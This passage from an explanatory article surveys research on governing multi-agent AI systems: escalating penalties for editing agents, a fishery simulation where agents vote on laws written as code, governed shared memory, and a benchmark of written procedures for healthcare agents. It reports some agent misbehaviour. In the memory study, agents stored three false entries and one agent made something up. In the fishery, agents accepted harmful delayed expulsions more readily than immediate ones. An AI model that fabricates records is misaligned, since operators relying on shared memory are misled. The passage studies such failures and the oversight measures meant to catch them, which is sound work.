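| Rules that suit local conditions | Each language edition has its own rules on AI |
| People can help change the rules they live under | Editors propose and adopt policies |
| Users, or people who answer to them, monitor behaviour | Watchlists and version histories |
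| Penalties start small and increase | Warnings, then short blocks, then longer ones |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Talk pages and third opinions |
| Outside authorities let users organise themselves | The Wikimedia Foundation leaves most content rules to volunteers |
| Large systems consist of smaller ones | Disputes can move from one article to a subject group and then to the whole edition |

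The parallel between a fishery and a shared artifact is loose, since fish that one person catches are gone for everyone else, while any number of people can read the same article. But contributors can use up the time of those who check changes, and fast agents can do so very quickly.

Johnson applies the principle of increasing penalties to agents: first a warning, then slower access, then loss of rights, and finally a ban. Agents whose errors look random first go into quarantine, because random errors suggest a bug, while errors that follow a pattern suggest intent. This is so far only a design, since the simulation never triggered the penalties and didn't test the discussions before votes.

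### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm used a simulated fishery to test the principle that users should help make the rules. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake holds 100, the agents can eat 35 fish every round, because the remaining 65 are more than enough to refill it. If it holds only 56, taking 35 leaves 21, which double to 42. Taking 35 again leaves seven, which double to 14, so the agents starve in the third round.

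The agents can write laws as short Python programs, for example to limit catches, share savings or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery and shows the agents a summary of the effects. The agents then vote, and a law that passes runs automatically in every later round, so it applies even if they forget it.

When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups with laws got through all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 21 of 40 without laws. Rehm made six such comparisons, however, and after correcting for this, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the lake could not feed everyone, laws were a poor substitute for more food, and only one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation. Starting these groups with a reserve of 100 units raised the figure to 11, and so did giving the agents more time to reason.

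The votes depended heavily on what the summary displayed. Agents cast 8% of their ballots for a law expelling a member when the summary showed who would be removed at once, and 55% when the same expulsion would happen in a later round. Two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so the agents hadn't overlooked it. If agents review code in the same way, they may accept a change that causes harm later more easily than one that fails a test today. However, Rehm's agents were competing for food and had no artifact to keep consistent.

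### Governed memory and added procedures

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) applies some of Ostrom's ideas to what agents remember. In its design, each agent keeps private notes suited to its own role. A note enters the shared memory only after somebody has checked the evidence for it and approved it, and a correction is stored beside the old entry instead of replacing it. The private notes are meant to keep the agents from all becoming alike and making more similar mistakes.

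The evidence comes from one running system with 12 recorded events and no comparison group. Before the system had these rules, an automatic memory file contained three plausible but false entries, which stayed there until an audit. An agent also made something up after the rules were added, and the operator responded by adding a rule about when agents should abstain. These cases show that people can run such a memory and trace its errors, but Cuadros and colleagues don't claim that it works better than the alternatives.

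In September 2026, Johnson (a different Johnson) and Naimi reported a more direct test of whether added rules improve an agent's work, in *When Agent Governance Helps*. They put a written procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task in a healthcare benchmark, where an agent handles cases such as a doctor's request for an insurer's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 of the 25 approval tasks with the procedure and 6 without it. Some other leading models gained almost nothing, and a few did worse with it on other kinds of case.

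Shorter or more specific instructions often did better. On a weaker model, the full procedure slightly lowered the average score. One sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved raised complete successes from 2 to 4 out of 20. Giving Opus 4.8 a description of what a finished case should contain, based on that case's own policy and published standards, raised its result on approval requests to 17 of 25. But on care management, the general procedure did better than the specific one.

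Most of these differences are uncertain because the test had so few tasks, but they suggest that rules take up some of an agent's capacity. Loading a project's whole rulebook into every run could therefore make some agents perform worse. Only one agent worked on each task, so the test can't show whether a written procedure would stop agents from undoing each other's work.
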